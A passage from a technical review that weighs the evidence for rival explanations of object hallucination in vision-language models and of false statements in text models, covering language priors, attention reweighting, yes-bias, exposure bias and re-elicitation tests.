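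Si and colleagues offer one picture as evidence for each of their own two causes. In the first, a person holds a spoon, and the model answers that there is no spoon, although some of its attention heads (the units that mix information between tokens) focus on the right spot. Si and colleagues infer that the model captured the spoon's features but had too little confidence when mapping them to the word. Attention to the right spot does not establish that the model captured those features, since the features passed on from there may still have been poor. The second picture shows a toilet, and the model wrongly answers that there is a sink. They attribute this to toilets and sinks often appearing together in training images, but they did not test the effect of varying how often the two did so.

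Their one intervention fits a shared mechanism rather better. The model answered "Yes" more often when they strengthened attention to the regions that already received most of it, and "No" more often when they strengthened attention to the other regions. Both effects occurred whether or not the first answer was correct and whether or not the object was there. They conclude that misallocated confidence plays a central role in object hallucination, which makes the two causes nearly the same again.

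Si and colleagues then present their own method, based on the observation that the most-attended regions tend to cluster when the object is present and scatter when it is absent. The method slightly strengthens attention around the centre of those regions and amplifies the resulting change in the model's activations. It raised accuracy on the three sets of COCO questions by 2.2 to 2.8 points over greedy decoding, a fairer baseline than sampling. An ablation supports the centring step, because without it accuracy on the adversarial set fell below that of the unmodified model.

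The claim that the method adds no fabrications is less well supported. The accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall) imply that false affirmations fell from about 9 to 6 per cent on the adversarial questions but rose from about 6 to 8 per cent on the popular ones. The gains suggest that the spread of attention carries some information about whether an object is present. They don't show that omissions come from low confidence or that fabrications come from objects that often appear together. Si and colleagues built their method on these two explanations, which are thinly tested, like the one they replace.

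### Varying the prior and the image separately

The most direct evidence that priors matter comes from images that contradict them. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) used pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They measured the prior as the model's preference for the expected answer when given no image, and varied the image's clarity with blur and noise. For ten of eleven open models, answers followed the image more often when it was clearer and when the prior was weaker. The two effects were mostly additive, much like the two parts of the margin above.

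They also manipulated the prior in three LLaVA models by adding words before the statement the model had to complete. The answers moved in the predicted direction. Because the image stayed the same, poor visibility cannot explain the change.

The effect was real but small. Clarity and prior strength together explained only 3 to 10 per cent of the deviance, a measure of prediction error, on examples that Vankadaru and DuTell had held back from fitting, so individual cases depended mostly on other factors. They had also kept only examples on which a model without the image preferred the expected answer. This selection suits a study of conflicts between image and prior, but it cannot be used to estimate how many everyday hallucinations involve such a conflict.

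In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 124 artificial scenes, each with an unusual object present and a typical one edited out. They varied what they call the contextual prior by putting a misleading statement before the question, ranging from "I suspect there is no [object]" to "I am certain there is no [object]". They varied visibility by cropping the image more and more tightly around the object. In four InternVL2.5 models of different sizes, firmer statements led to more missed objects at every level of cropping, and tighter crops led to fewer at every level of firmness, so neither factor alone could account for the errors.

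A user's statement is a poor substitute for a learned language prior, though. A model may deny an object because it defers to the user, even if its training text gave it no expectation about what belongs in the scene. The experiment shows that text can override an image, which is a broader claim than the one behind contrastive decoding.

The balance between the two factors also differed between models. The smaller InstructBLIP model scored 89.1 out of 100 for recognising the unusual object in cropped images, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.7. For resistance to misleading statements, InstructBLIP scored 8.4 and Gemini 91.5. This second score also counts errors the models made when given no misleading statement, so it does not measure the effect of the text alone. Even so, a gap this large makes it unlikely that one ranking of causes fits every model.

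*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to a learned prior. Five models completed captions such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach" for an image in which the women play soccer and the men volleyball. In all five, errors were more likely the more strongly the text alone favoured a wrong word over the right one. This correlation does not establish that the prior caused the errors, because a word that the text makes unlikely may also name something unusual that is harder to recognise.

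Many of these errors are unlikely to come from a failure to recognise the activity in the image. When Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong text-only answer after seeing the image, it recognised the correct activity in 92.9 per cent of cases when a follow-up question asked about it directly. But it rejected misleading combinations, such as women playing volleyball, in only 16.1 per cent of these cases, compared with 59.8 per cent of those where it had corrected its answer after seeing the image. The model may have followed the text, or it may have recognised both games and linked them to the wrong people.

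### Colours and materials

The explanation might also hold for only some properties of an object. In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) tested three models on 10,791 questions, such as whether a jacket is leather, where the correct answer was "No". They measured the language prior by replacing the image with a uniform grey one. Black, white and noisy images gave similar values.

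Across individual questions, the prior correlated only weakly with errors, at 0.07 to 0.18, while what the paper calls the visual signal correlated at 0.76 to 0.84. The comparison is lopsided because this visual signal is the whole margin with the image, which already includes the prior, and the model answers "Yes" exactly when that margin is positive. A quantity that determines the answer will naturally predict errors better than one of its parts. The same problem affects the finding that none of 278 cases with a prior towards "Yes" and an image margin towards "No" was a hallucination. In all of these cases, the negative margin meant that the model answered "No", which was correct.

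Comparing words with each other avoids this circularity. Across 49 colour words, a word's average prior correlated at 0.42 with its rate of wrong "Yes" answers. For materials, the correlation was 0.03. Language priors may therefore help explain why a model invents some colours more than others, but they do not seem to explain the differences between materials.

Zhang and colleagues attribute colour errors to a badly placed decision threshold. Their remedy subtracts a multiple of the prior from the margin with the image, and it cut wrong "Yes" answers about colours by 11.6 to 17.4 points. On materials it changed nothing in two of the three models. This is very nearly contrastive decoding with a grey image. With greedy decoding, the contrastive formula gives "Yes" when

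(1 + a) · m_image − a · m_grey > 0

where m_image and m_grey are the margins with the real and the grey image. Dividing by 1 + *a* turns this into the rule that Zhang and colleagues use, with *a*/(1 + *a*) as the multiple. The colour results therefore suit the language-prior explanation at least as well as theirs. A constant push towards "No" might have worked too, since the models affirmed colours too often to begin with. A sham control of that kind would help to decide between these explanations.

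Some of the apparent hallucinations came from the labels. Of 20 wrong "Yes" answers about steel, 18 concerned objects that looked metallic, and excluding such cases reduced the error rate for steel from 45.5 to 4.5 per cent. The same check changed nothing for leather, rubber and paper.

### A shared pathway in five models

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, make the best case for a common mechanism. They used activation patching on five models with different designs. They ran each model on a normal image and again with noise added to the image tokens, then copied one component's activations from the first run into the second. If the margin recovers, that component carries information that affects the answer.

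They compared questions about absent objects that a model had answered correctly with questions on which it had hallucinated. They assigned components with a larger effect on correct answers to a "visual grounding pathway" and those with a larger effect on wrong answers to a "hallucination pathway". In all five models, the grounding components were mostly in the middle and later layers, while the hallucination components were mostly in early layers and at both ends of the network. But the models' layer-by-layer profiles hardly correlated, and two sizes of InternVL3 were no more alike than unrelated models.

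Liu and colleagues then scaled down the output of the hallucination pathway, using separate questions to choose how much. Wrong "Yes" answers fell by 40 to 76 per cent, while accuracy fell by two points at most. Scaling down randomly chosen components did not produce a similar reduction in the three models they tested. If half the questions are about absent objects, as in POPE's design, the share of present objects that a model misses equals twice its total error rate minus its rate of wrong "Yes" answers. The last column below uses this formula, and all figures are percentages.

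| Model | Wrong "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Implied missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 → 4.0 | 88.2 → 87.2 | 15.2 → 21.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0 → 3.0 | 88.5 → 88.5 | 18.0 → 20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4 → 4.4 | 84.8 → 84.6 | 12.0 → 26.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6 → 5.6 | 88.4 → 86.4 | 7.6 → 21.6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5 → 9.0 | 88.0 → 87.8 | 8.5 → 15.4 |

Suppressing the pathway did not raise accuracy in any of the models, because they invented fewer objects but missed more real ones. That looks like a shift in the threshold for answering "Yes". The way Liu and colleagues found the pathway makes this likely. Every correct answer in their comparison was "No" and every wrong one was "Yes", so a component that favours "Yes" on any question would have counted as part of the hallucination pathway.

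Results from AMBER, another benchmark, suggest that the suppression does not push models towards "No" on every kind of question. It reduced wrong "Yes" answers about relations between objects by 36 to 47 per cent in three models, but had little or no effect on questions about attributes in three of the five models. A general push should have reduced errors on attributes too, unless the models favoured "Yes" over "No" by a larger margin in those errors.

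The study does not show that the pathway is linked to language priors. When a model hallucinated, restoring the grounding components moved its answer towards the false "Yes". Liu and colleagues suggest that a language prior had taken over these components. But the text was identical in the normal and noisy runs, so the difference must have come from the image. The model may have misread a detail, or recognised a scene in which the object is usually found. Only the second possibility resembles the language-prior explanation, and no experiment in the study varied the prior.

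A pathway common to all five models would not be a single cause either. Vankadaru and DuTell traced how evidence about an object travels from the image tokens to the answer. In the nine models they compared, it arrived at about the same depth in the network whether the image agreed with the prior or contradicted it. This seems to be the route these models ordinarily use to read images. A blurred fork, a strong expectation of a parrot and a toilet mistaken for a sink could all produce wrong answers through the same layers. Suppressing part of this route could reduce errors that have several different causes, but it would probably also make some correct answers wrong.

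## Object hallucination and too little attention to the image

In the margin formula above, a model can get an object wrong because its prior is too strong or because the image changes the answer too little. Many researchers blame the second term and argue that vision-language models hallucinate mainly because they attend too little to the image. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the image-centric hypothesis. It suggests raising the attention weights on image tokens or lowering those on text.

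### Raising image attention and cutting text attention

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, started from a behaviour they called text inertia. When a model had named an absent object in a description, they removed the image, kept only the text before the object's name and let the model continue. All three models they tested often named the same object again. This suggests that the models were relying on the text, though a model could also guess many objects that are in the picture from the text alone. They also measured LLaVA's attention as it generated descriptions and found that only a small share went to its 576 image tokens.

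Their method, PAI (Pay Attention to Image), changes the scores that a softmax then turns into attention weights. For an image token with score *s*:

s_new = s + α · |s|

With α = 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 3. Its exponential grows from 7.4 to 20.1, and the other tokens lose weight because the weights must add up to one. PAI also subtracts the output of a run without the image, at a tenth of VCD's usual strength. With greedy decoding, PAI lowered CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5 from 46.6 to 24.8 per cent.

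The gain depends heavily on α. In a separate run on LLaVA-1.5, the scores were as follows, with F1 computed on the objects in the captions:

| α | CHAIR-S | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| without PAI | 46.2 | 75.9 |
| 0.2 | 47.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 62.6 |

The weakest settings did not improve CHAIR-S, so the subtraction probably contributed little on this model. Most of the benefit appeared between 0.4 and 0.5, and at 0.6 the captions lost much of their correct content, so the recommended value of 0.5 is close to the point where the method starts to damage captions. Results were better for another model, Shikra, whose CHAIR-S fell from 56.2 to 37.2 at α = 0.6 while F1 rose from 74.6 to 76.7, which shorter or emptier captions would not explain. PAI also has a stylistic drawback, since its captions tend to repeat the same image content from one sentence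 to the next, according to *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025).

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for the attention heads responsible for hallucination. They switched off each of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads in turn and measured how much more this reduced the probability of hallucinated words than of correct ones. The 20 heads with the largest difference, which they called hallucination heads, gave 4.75 times as much attention to text as to the image. Their decoding method, AD-HH, sets the text attention of any of these heads to zero whenever it exceeds 40 per cent of the head's total. With AD-HH, CHAIR-S fell from 51.8 to 29.6 per cent on LLaVA-1.5 and from 40.6 to 35.2 per cent on MiniGPT-4.

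One result in the same study fits poorly with the image-centric hypothesis. When Yang and colleagues multiplied the image attention of the hallucination heads by up to 3.5, the hallucination rate did not fall. Cutting text attention did lower the rate, and it worked better on these heads than on random ones. So the heads matter, but too little image attention may not be the reason.

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) compared fine-tuning selected attention heads with fine-tuning random ones. They selected 32 heads based on both how far a head's attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words and how much switching the head off changed the probability of those words. On 200 images, fine-tuning only these heads brought CHAIR-S down to 10.0 per cent, while the same training on random heads from the same layers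 left it at 40.0 per cent, no better than the untrained model. This rules out extra training as the whole explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the training rewarded short reference captions over the model's own hallucinated ones. The full method, which added a penalty on object words when image attention was low, cut the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words and lowered recall from 0.78 to 0.70.

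### Attention sinks and the meaning of a low weight

Attention sinks make a low share of attention for the image hard to interpret. These are tokens that receive a lot of attention although they carry little meaning. An attention head's weights must add up to one even when no token is useful to it, and models tend to put the surplus on a token such as the marker that opens the text. In LLaVA, this marker and a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant come before the image. Chan and colleagues call everything before the image the system part of the input, and cite earlier findings that it often takes more than 70 per cent of the attention in a model's decoder, leaving less than 30 per cent for the image and the question. For this reason, Yang and colleagues left the system tokens out when they compared text with image.

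Low attention to the image is correlated with hallucination. For captions by LLaVA-1.5, *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) sorted the object words into groups by how strongly the model attended to the image when writing them. About 28 per cent of the words in the lowest group were hallucinations, against 9 to 12 per cent in the other groups. *Conscious Gaze* (2025) reports that 67 per cent of InstructBLIP's hallucinations came after image attention had dropped below 20 per cent, but that figure means little unless we know what share of all words came after the drop. The correlation could also arise because the model names the obvious objects first, so that words late in a caption have both less image attention and more errors.

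A model can also attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used images in which people had marked the region that answers a question. In several model families, the deeper layers attended more to that region than to the rest of the image, whether or not the model answered correctly. A token with a small attention weight can also have a large influence, because the attention head multiplies the weight by a value vector, which may be large. *Focus Matters* (2026) found such influence from low-attention tokens inside vision encoders. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) attributes hallucination to too much attention to either the text or the image. If so, raising attention to the image would be the wrong remedy in some cases.

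### Moving attention between system, image and text

Chan and colleagues object that earlier papers assumed the image gets too little attention without measuring the shortage, and then took a method's success as confirmation. Liu, Zheng and Chen did measure the image's share of attention, as did Yang and colleagues. But neither team established how much attention the image needs, so their measurements don't show that its share is too small.

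Chan and colleagues define insufficient and redundant attention by experiment. Attention to one part of the input is insufficient if increasing it improves performance, and redundant if removing it improves performance or does no harm. They therefore still infer a shortage of attention from the success of an intervention, which is close to the habit they criticise. But their study improves on earlier ones by comparing interventions for which rival hypotheses predict different results.

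Their own system-mediated hypothesis is that redundant attention to the system part starves both the image and the text, which in these tests is just the user's question. To test it, they take all the attention from one source *s* and divide it between the two other parts in proportion to what each already has. For a recipient *r*:

new_r = old_r + old_s · old_r / (sum of both recipients' old shares)

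Suppose the system part has 0.70 of the attention, the image 0.20 and the text 0.10. Redistributing the system part's attention in proportion to the other two shares raises the image to 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.20/0.30 = 0.67 and the text to 0.33. Redistributing the text's attention the same way raises the system part to 0.78 and the image to only 0.22. Further experiments moved all of one part's attention to a single recipient.

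They made these changes in the last eight of the 32 layers of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, since changes elsewhere mostly lowered accuracy or brought no consistent gain. They targeted the yes-bias, a tendency to answer "Yes" whatever the question. All six main benchmarks use pairs of nearly identical questions or images, where the correct answer is "Yes" for one and "No" for the other.

If the image-centric hypothesis is right, they reasoned, moving attention to the image should help more than moving it to the text. If theirs is right, taking attention from the system part should help more than taking it from the text. On HallusionBench, a benchmark of charts, optical illusions and other difficult images, 42.17 per cent of the correct answers are "Yes". The results in per cent were:

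| Late-layer transfer | Accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 45.64 | 89.80 |
| text to image | 47.21 | 83.39 |
| system to image | 51.52 | 65.82 |
| system to image and text | 53.31 | 59.62 |
| system to text | 58.04 | 39.12 |

Removing the system attention without giving it to anything else left accuracy almost unchanged, at 45.74. PAI left it exactly unchanged.

The second and third rows distinguish the hypotheses less well than they seem to, because the system part has more attention to give. With the shares in the example above, a text-to-image transfer raises the image's share from 0.20 to 0.30, while a system-to-image transfer raises it to 0.90. An image-centric researcher would therefore also expect the system-to-image transfer to work better. The last row is harder to explain under the image-centric hypothesis, because the largest gain came from the system-to-text transfer,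 which gave the image no extra attention. That transfer also did better than system-to-image on NaturalBench, SugarCrepe and Winoground, and matched it on BEAF.

The question remains open for long captions. Text inertia concerns a model's reliance on what it has already written, and a model answering a yes/no question has not written anything yet. Liu, Zheng and Chen expected the problem to be less noticeable with yes/no questions.

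### Better answers or fewer "Yes" answers

On the sixth benchmark, MME, however, dividing the system attention between image and text lowered accuracy from 78.98 to 72.83 per cent, and moving all of it to the text lowered accuracy to 61.25 per cent. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the questions. Many MME questions ask whether a picture shows a certain landmark, film or type of scene, and a coarse overall impression is often enough to answer them, while the other benchmarks depend on small details. On this account, attention to the system part encourages the model to merge its inputs into a coarse representation, and the model defaults to "Yes" when that representation is not informative enough. Redistribution, they argue, gives the model access to detail, which improves accuracy on the other five benchmarks but reduces it on MME.

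They offer two further pieces of evidence. On POPE, redistribution improved accuracy only on the adversarial questions, where a coarse impression of the image is misleading. It also made the internal representations of image and text less alike. On MME, for example, their average similarity fell from 0.136 to 0.090. This drop could have a simpler cause, though. If image and text tokens both draw on the same system tokens, removing that shared input will make them less alike whether or not they gain any detail.

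A threshold shift would explain the accuracy results more simply. The transfer made "Yes" rarer on every benchmark, and MME was the only one of the six where the model already answered "No" too often. On HallusionBench, a program that always answered "No" would score 57.83 per cent, which is two fewer correct answers out of 951 than the best transfer.

Signal-detection theory offers a way to check. Its measure d′ describes how well a model separates questions whose answer is "Yes" from those whose answer is "No", however readily it says "Yes":

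d′ = z(share of "Yes" when "Yes" is correct) − z(share of "Yes" when "No" is correct)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If the model's margins on both kinds of question follow bell curves of equal width, a pure threshold shift leaves d′ unchanged. The values in the last column follow from the accuracy and "Yes" rates that Chan and colleagues report, provided every answer was "Yes" or "No". The arrows show the effect of dividing the system attention between image and text.

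| Benchmark | "Yes" correct (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | Accuracy (%) | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34.1 | 44.7 → 32.6 | 83.7 → 88.4 | 2.21 → 2.30 |
| HallusionBench | 42.2 | 89.8 → 59.6 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| MME | 50.0 | 42.3 → 29.0 | 79.0 → 72.8 | 1.67 → 1.59 |
| NaturalBench | 50.0 | 85.7 → 66.7 | 60.2 → 66.0 | 1.05 → 0.93 |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0 | 92.0 → 85.7 | 57.5 → 62.8 | 1.60 → 1.55 |
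| Winoground | 50.0 | 95.4 → 75.4 | 53.4 → 57.9 | 0.84 → 0.51 |

The d′ values are rough where nearly every answer was "Yes", as on Winoground. Still, d′ fell on four of the six benchmarks, including three where accuracy rose by more than four points. On HallusionBench, d′ rose from 0.22 to 0.34 with the system-to-text transfer, but with 951 questions that could be chance. With the system-to-image transfer, d′ stayed about the same, at 0.23, so a lower rate of "Yes" is enough to explain the accuracy gain of almost six points.

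On POPE, d′ rose slightly for all three sets of questions, from 1.94 to 2.12 on the adversarial set, from 2.36 to 2.50 on the popular set and from 2.61 to 2.70 on the random set. The model may therefore have become slightly better at separating present from absent objects. But d′ rose even in the two sets where accuracy fell, so the difference between the sets comes mostly from where the model's threshold already was. Doubling the image attention of Yang and colleagues' hallucination heads, an image-centric method, scored higher on POPE overall than system redistribution, at 87.67 per cent against 87.20.

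A yes-bias is a badly placed threshold, so a threshold shift does not count against a theory of the yes-bias. The transfers are good evidence that late-layer attention affects how readily this model answers "Yes". The claim that they give it access to finer detail has much less support, and two of the study's own checks count against it. On the NaturalBench questions with options A and B, redistribution raised accuracy only from 68.94 to 69.33 per cent, although better access to detail should have helped there too. In the other check, the model was given an image of a pizza topped with strawberries and asked whether the scene was normal. Redistribution changed its answer from "Yes" to "No", but its explanation described the topping as unusual both before and after the change. Chan and colleagues present both results as signs that the mechanism is specific to yes/no answers, which seems right.

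One could test this by comparing the transfer with a constant shift like the one Bendre and colleagues tried on POPE, chosen on separate questions to produce the same rate of "Yes" answers. If the shift raised accuracy just as much, the transfer would have no benefit beyond moving the threshold.

### The same test on other models

LLaVA-NeXT, a related model of about the same size but with better training, improved on the same five benchmarks, but its accuracy on MME fell from 75.70 to 40.61 per cent. This is worse than guessing, so the transfer may have stopped the model from giving usable answers to many of the questions.

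On the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the gains became inconsistent. Dividing the system attention between image and text raised accuracy on HallusionBench from 50.89 to 51.31 per cent and on SugarCrepe from 68.35 to 68.96. It lowered accuracy on NaturalBench and Winoground by more than a percentage point each, and it made "Yes" answers more common on three of the five benchmarks tested. Transferring system attention to only one of the two still helped. Accuracy reached 61.30 per cent on HallusionBench and 74.40 on SugarCrepe when the attention went to the image, and 60.99 and 74.62 when it went to the text.

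Chan and colleagues conclude that the imbalance takes a different form in larger models. That may be true, but their hypothesis does not predict which form. If both image and text lack attention, dividing the surplus between them should work about as well as giving it all to one. On this model, giving it all to either one added roughly ten points on HallusionBench, while dividing it added less than half a point. Giving it to the image also helped as much as giving it to the text, so the ranking that counted against the image-centric hypothesis on the smaller model does not appear here.

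Qwen2-VL comes from a different model family, and here the gains all but vanish. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Benchmark | No change | System to image and text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 89.15 | 89.16 | 86.08 |
| HallusionBench | 69.10 | 69.36 | 68.59 |
| MME | 86.56 | 86.41 | 86.22 |
| NaturalBench | 74.75 | 74.90 | 74.67 |
| SugarCrepe | 77.09 | 77.31 | 72.69 |
| Winoground | 75.00 | 75.00 | 73.83 |

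No gain exceeds 0.5 per cent. Chan and colleagues suggest that Qwen's joint training of image encoder and decoder may have led it to allocate attention more efficiently. They nevertheless read the results as "compelling support" for their core arguments across model families, because system redistribution beat text-to-image transfer on every benchmark and lowered accuracy only on MME, as it had on the smaller LLaVA-1.5.

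Neither reason is strong. Both hypotheses predicted improvements, and neither intervention produced a meaningful one on Qwen2-VL. The text-to-image transfer takes attention away from the question, so its losses show that late layers of this model still use the question, but not whether the image has enough attention. A system-to-image transfer would have tested that more fairly, but the comparison does not include one. The 0.15-point drop on MME amounts to about four questions out of 2,374, and the gain on HallusionBench to two or three out of 951.

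By the study's definitions, the Qwen results support half of the hypothesis. Removing the late system attention did little harm, so that attention looks redundant. Redirecting it to the image and the text brought almost no benefit, so neither had too little. The model still answered about three in ten HallusionBench questions wrongly, and those errors must have some other source. Chan and colleagues could fairly reply that they set out to explain the yes-bias and that Qwen2-VL may not have much of one. They report only its accuracy, not how often it answered "Yes". But that reply would limit the hypothesis to models like LLaVA, and they would have to drop the claim that it is supported across model families.

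### The amount and the pattern of attention

All of these transfers change how much attention the image gets. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Looking Is Not Enough* that the pattern of attention matters more than the amount. In their main example, LLaVA-1.5 was asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. It wrongly answered "Yes", and its attention to the image was highest at the layer that produced the answer.

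To describe the pattern, they lay out each head's attention weights on the grid of image patches. For every patch, they add up the weights of its four neighbours and subtract four times its own weight. They square the results, add them up and take the square root, then average over heads to get the layer's energy. A region of even attention contributes nothing, while a single patch with weight *w* surrounded by zeros contributes √20 · *w*, about 4.5 *w*. High energy therefore tends to mean that attention falls in scattered spikes.

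They then took questions from MME that the model had answered wrongly and read off the answer that each layer would have given. The layer with the most image attention had the right answer in 7.7 per cent of cases, and the layer with the least energy in 43 per cent. But these are yes/no questions, so any layer whose answer differed from the wrong final answer was right, and a layer that answered at random would have been right about half the time. Cao and colleagues interpret the low-energy layer as briefly recovering the truth, but it may just not have settled on an answer yet.

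Their method provides a better comparison of energy and image attention as guides to which layers to use. It subtracts the logits of the layer with the highest energy from the final logits, much as VCD subtracts those of an impaired run. For captions, it also adds a little of the low-energy layer's logits. On LLaVA-1.5, the method lowered CHAIR-S from 50.0 to 40.6 per cent, with almost no change in caption length or recall. When Cao and colleagues selected layers by their amount of image attention instead, CHAIR-S fell only to 48.0, a worse result than the 45.4 they got by always using layer 20.

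However, energy depends on both the amount of attention a layer gives the image and the pattern of that attention, according to an appendix. Doubling every attention weight in a layer doubles its energy. Scaling every layer's image attention to the same total before computing the energy would separate the two. This method changes the logits and leaves the attention as it was, so testing whether scattered attention causes hallucinations would take a different intervention.

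## False statements in text and the explanation from missing knowledge

Text-only language models also make false statements, and researchers call these hallucinations too. For these models, the word covers invented birthdays, translations unrelated to the original, and sometimes wrong answers to sums. Researchers have blamed a mismatch between training and use, gaps in what the models know, and benchmarks that reward guessing, and each explanation has its own remedy.

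### Exposure bias

A language model is trained to predict the next token in text that people wrote, but in use it also continues text it generated itself. This mismatch, and the harm it supposedly does, is called exposure bias. Suppose a model wrongly writes that a poet was born in Vienna. It was not trained to continue from its own mistakes, so it may go on to describe a Viennese childhood.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a training method on this explanation. For every token, a random draw decides whether the model sees the true previous token or one that it generated itself. The share of its own tokens grows as training proceeds. They tested the method on captions for COCO images, using two scores for the overlap with human captions, where higher is better:

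| Previous tokens during training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| always from human text | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| random tokens in place of the model's own | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| always from the model | 11.2 | 49.7 |

The version with random tokens is an early sham control, because it disturbs the preceding text as scheduled sampling does but without using the model's own mistakes. It produced about a fifth of scheduled sampling's gain on BLEU-4 and more than half of its gain on CIDEr, so some of the benefit probably came from training with noise. On a second task, parsing sentences, Bengio and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the method reduced the mismatch or just kept the model from fitting its 40,000 training examples too closely.

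Scheduled sampling was based on the assumption that the mismatch does serious harm. He, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They gave a model trained on Wikipedia the opening of an article, followed by a longer passage written either by people or by the model, and had it write the next 20 words. If exposure bias were serious, the continuation would be much better after the human passage, and the difference would grow as the passage got longer.

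For each measure of quality, He and colleagues divided the score for what the model wrote after human text by the score for what it wrote after its own text. With BLEU, the ratio was 0.998 for passages of 20 words and 1.003 for passages of 100. Only the ratio for a measure of diversity rose gradually, from 1.002 to 1.010. Human raters scored continuations of human text about 1 per cent higher for quality and 3 per cent higher for consistency with what came before. When the researchers shuffled the words of the human passage, the continuation was clearly worse at first, but the model recovered as it wrote on.

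None of these measures tests factual accuracy, though, so a model could score well with a fluent, consistent account of the poet's Viennese childhood even if that account were false. He et al. also point out that the original claim about exposure bias was never well defined, so their ratios are only proxies for it.

Wang and Sennrich (2020) counted hallucinations in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained German–English translation models on medical texts and tested them on other medical texts and on four unfamiliar kinds: IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. One model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it". Hallucinations made up 1 to 2 per cent of the medical translations and 33 to 35 per cent of the translations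 of unfamiliar texts.

Their remedy was minimum risk training, in which a model generates several translations of a sentence and learns to favour those closest to a human translation. This lowered the hallucination rate on unfamiliar texts from 35 to 29 per cent for one version of the model and from 33 to 26 per cent for another.

To look for the mechanism, Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities that a model gave to the correct translation and to an unrelated medical sentence of the same length. After the first few words, the original model gave the two about equal probabilities, which provided little basis for abandoning a translation that had started wrongly. Minimum risk training widened the difference. The wider difference supports the explanation better than the lower hallucination rate alone. However, the method also replaces word-by-word training with a score for the whole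 translation, which could account for part of the gain. More than a quarter of the translations of unfamiliar texts were still hallucinations, and Wang and Sennrich call exposure bias only "partially to blame".

The two studies are compatible because He and colleagues tested their model on the kind of text it had learned from, where Wang and Sennrich also found few hallucinations. However, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) later concluded in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that errors do accumulate and make the generated text worse. Exposure bias probably contributes to some hallucinations, by an amount that depends on the task and on how much the input differs from the training data.

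### Missing facts and retrieval

An intuitive explanation of a false answer is that the model does not know the right one. The fact may be too recent or too obscure to have appeared in its training data. The obvious remedy is to supply the fact. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can take the answer from them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which search or retrieval reduced hallucinations.

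Such a reduction does not show that the fact was missing, because a passage containing the answer would also help a model that had stored the fact but failed to produce it. People make this kind of error when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

### Asking the same question again

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a re-elicitation test to tell the two cases apart. When a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several different instructions and five decoding settings. An error is recoverable (they call it a semantic illusion) if any attempt produces the right answer. It is persistent (a confabulation) if none does and the model never expresses doubt. If no attempt succeeds but the model expresses doubt at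 least once, they classify the case as expressed uncertainty and do not count it as a hallucination.

They applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two fairly small open models, on short factual questions. With ten paraphrases, 62 per cent of the errors were recoverable, 36 per cent were persistent and 2 per cent were cases of uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", 64 per cent were recoverable, 4 per cent were persistent and 32 per cent were cases of uncertainty.

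Taken at face value, these figures mean that missing knowledge cannot explain most of the errors, because the models did produce the right answer at some point. But one success in many attempts is weak evidence of knowledge. For a typical recoverable error, only 13 per cent of the paraphrases brought out the right answer from Llama and 17 per cent from Gemma. Suppose a model has no more than a hunch and guesses right 5 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt. Its chance of at least one right answer in 30 attempts is

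1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not give hints that made the right answer more likely, but this check does not rule out lucky guesses. They treat the persistent share as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, since more paraphrases can only turn persistent errors into recoverable ones. For the same reason, the recoverable share may overstate how much the models know.

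Few researchers checked whether errors were recoverable before turning to new knowledge. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They classified 48 of the papers as needing new knowledge at least in part, and 41 of those had not tested whether the errors survived rephrasing. Many of the 48 present benchmarks or detectors, so not all are failed attempts at mitigation. Only 35 per cent of the 91 papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. In a separate survey of 24 first authors, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work did so.

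### What fourteen methods corrected and detected

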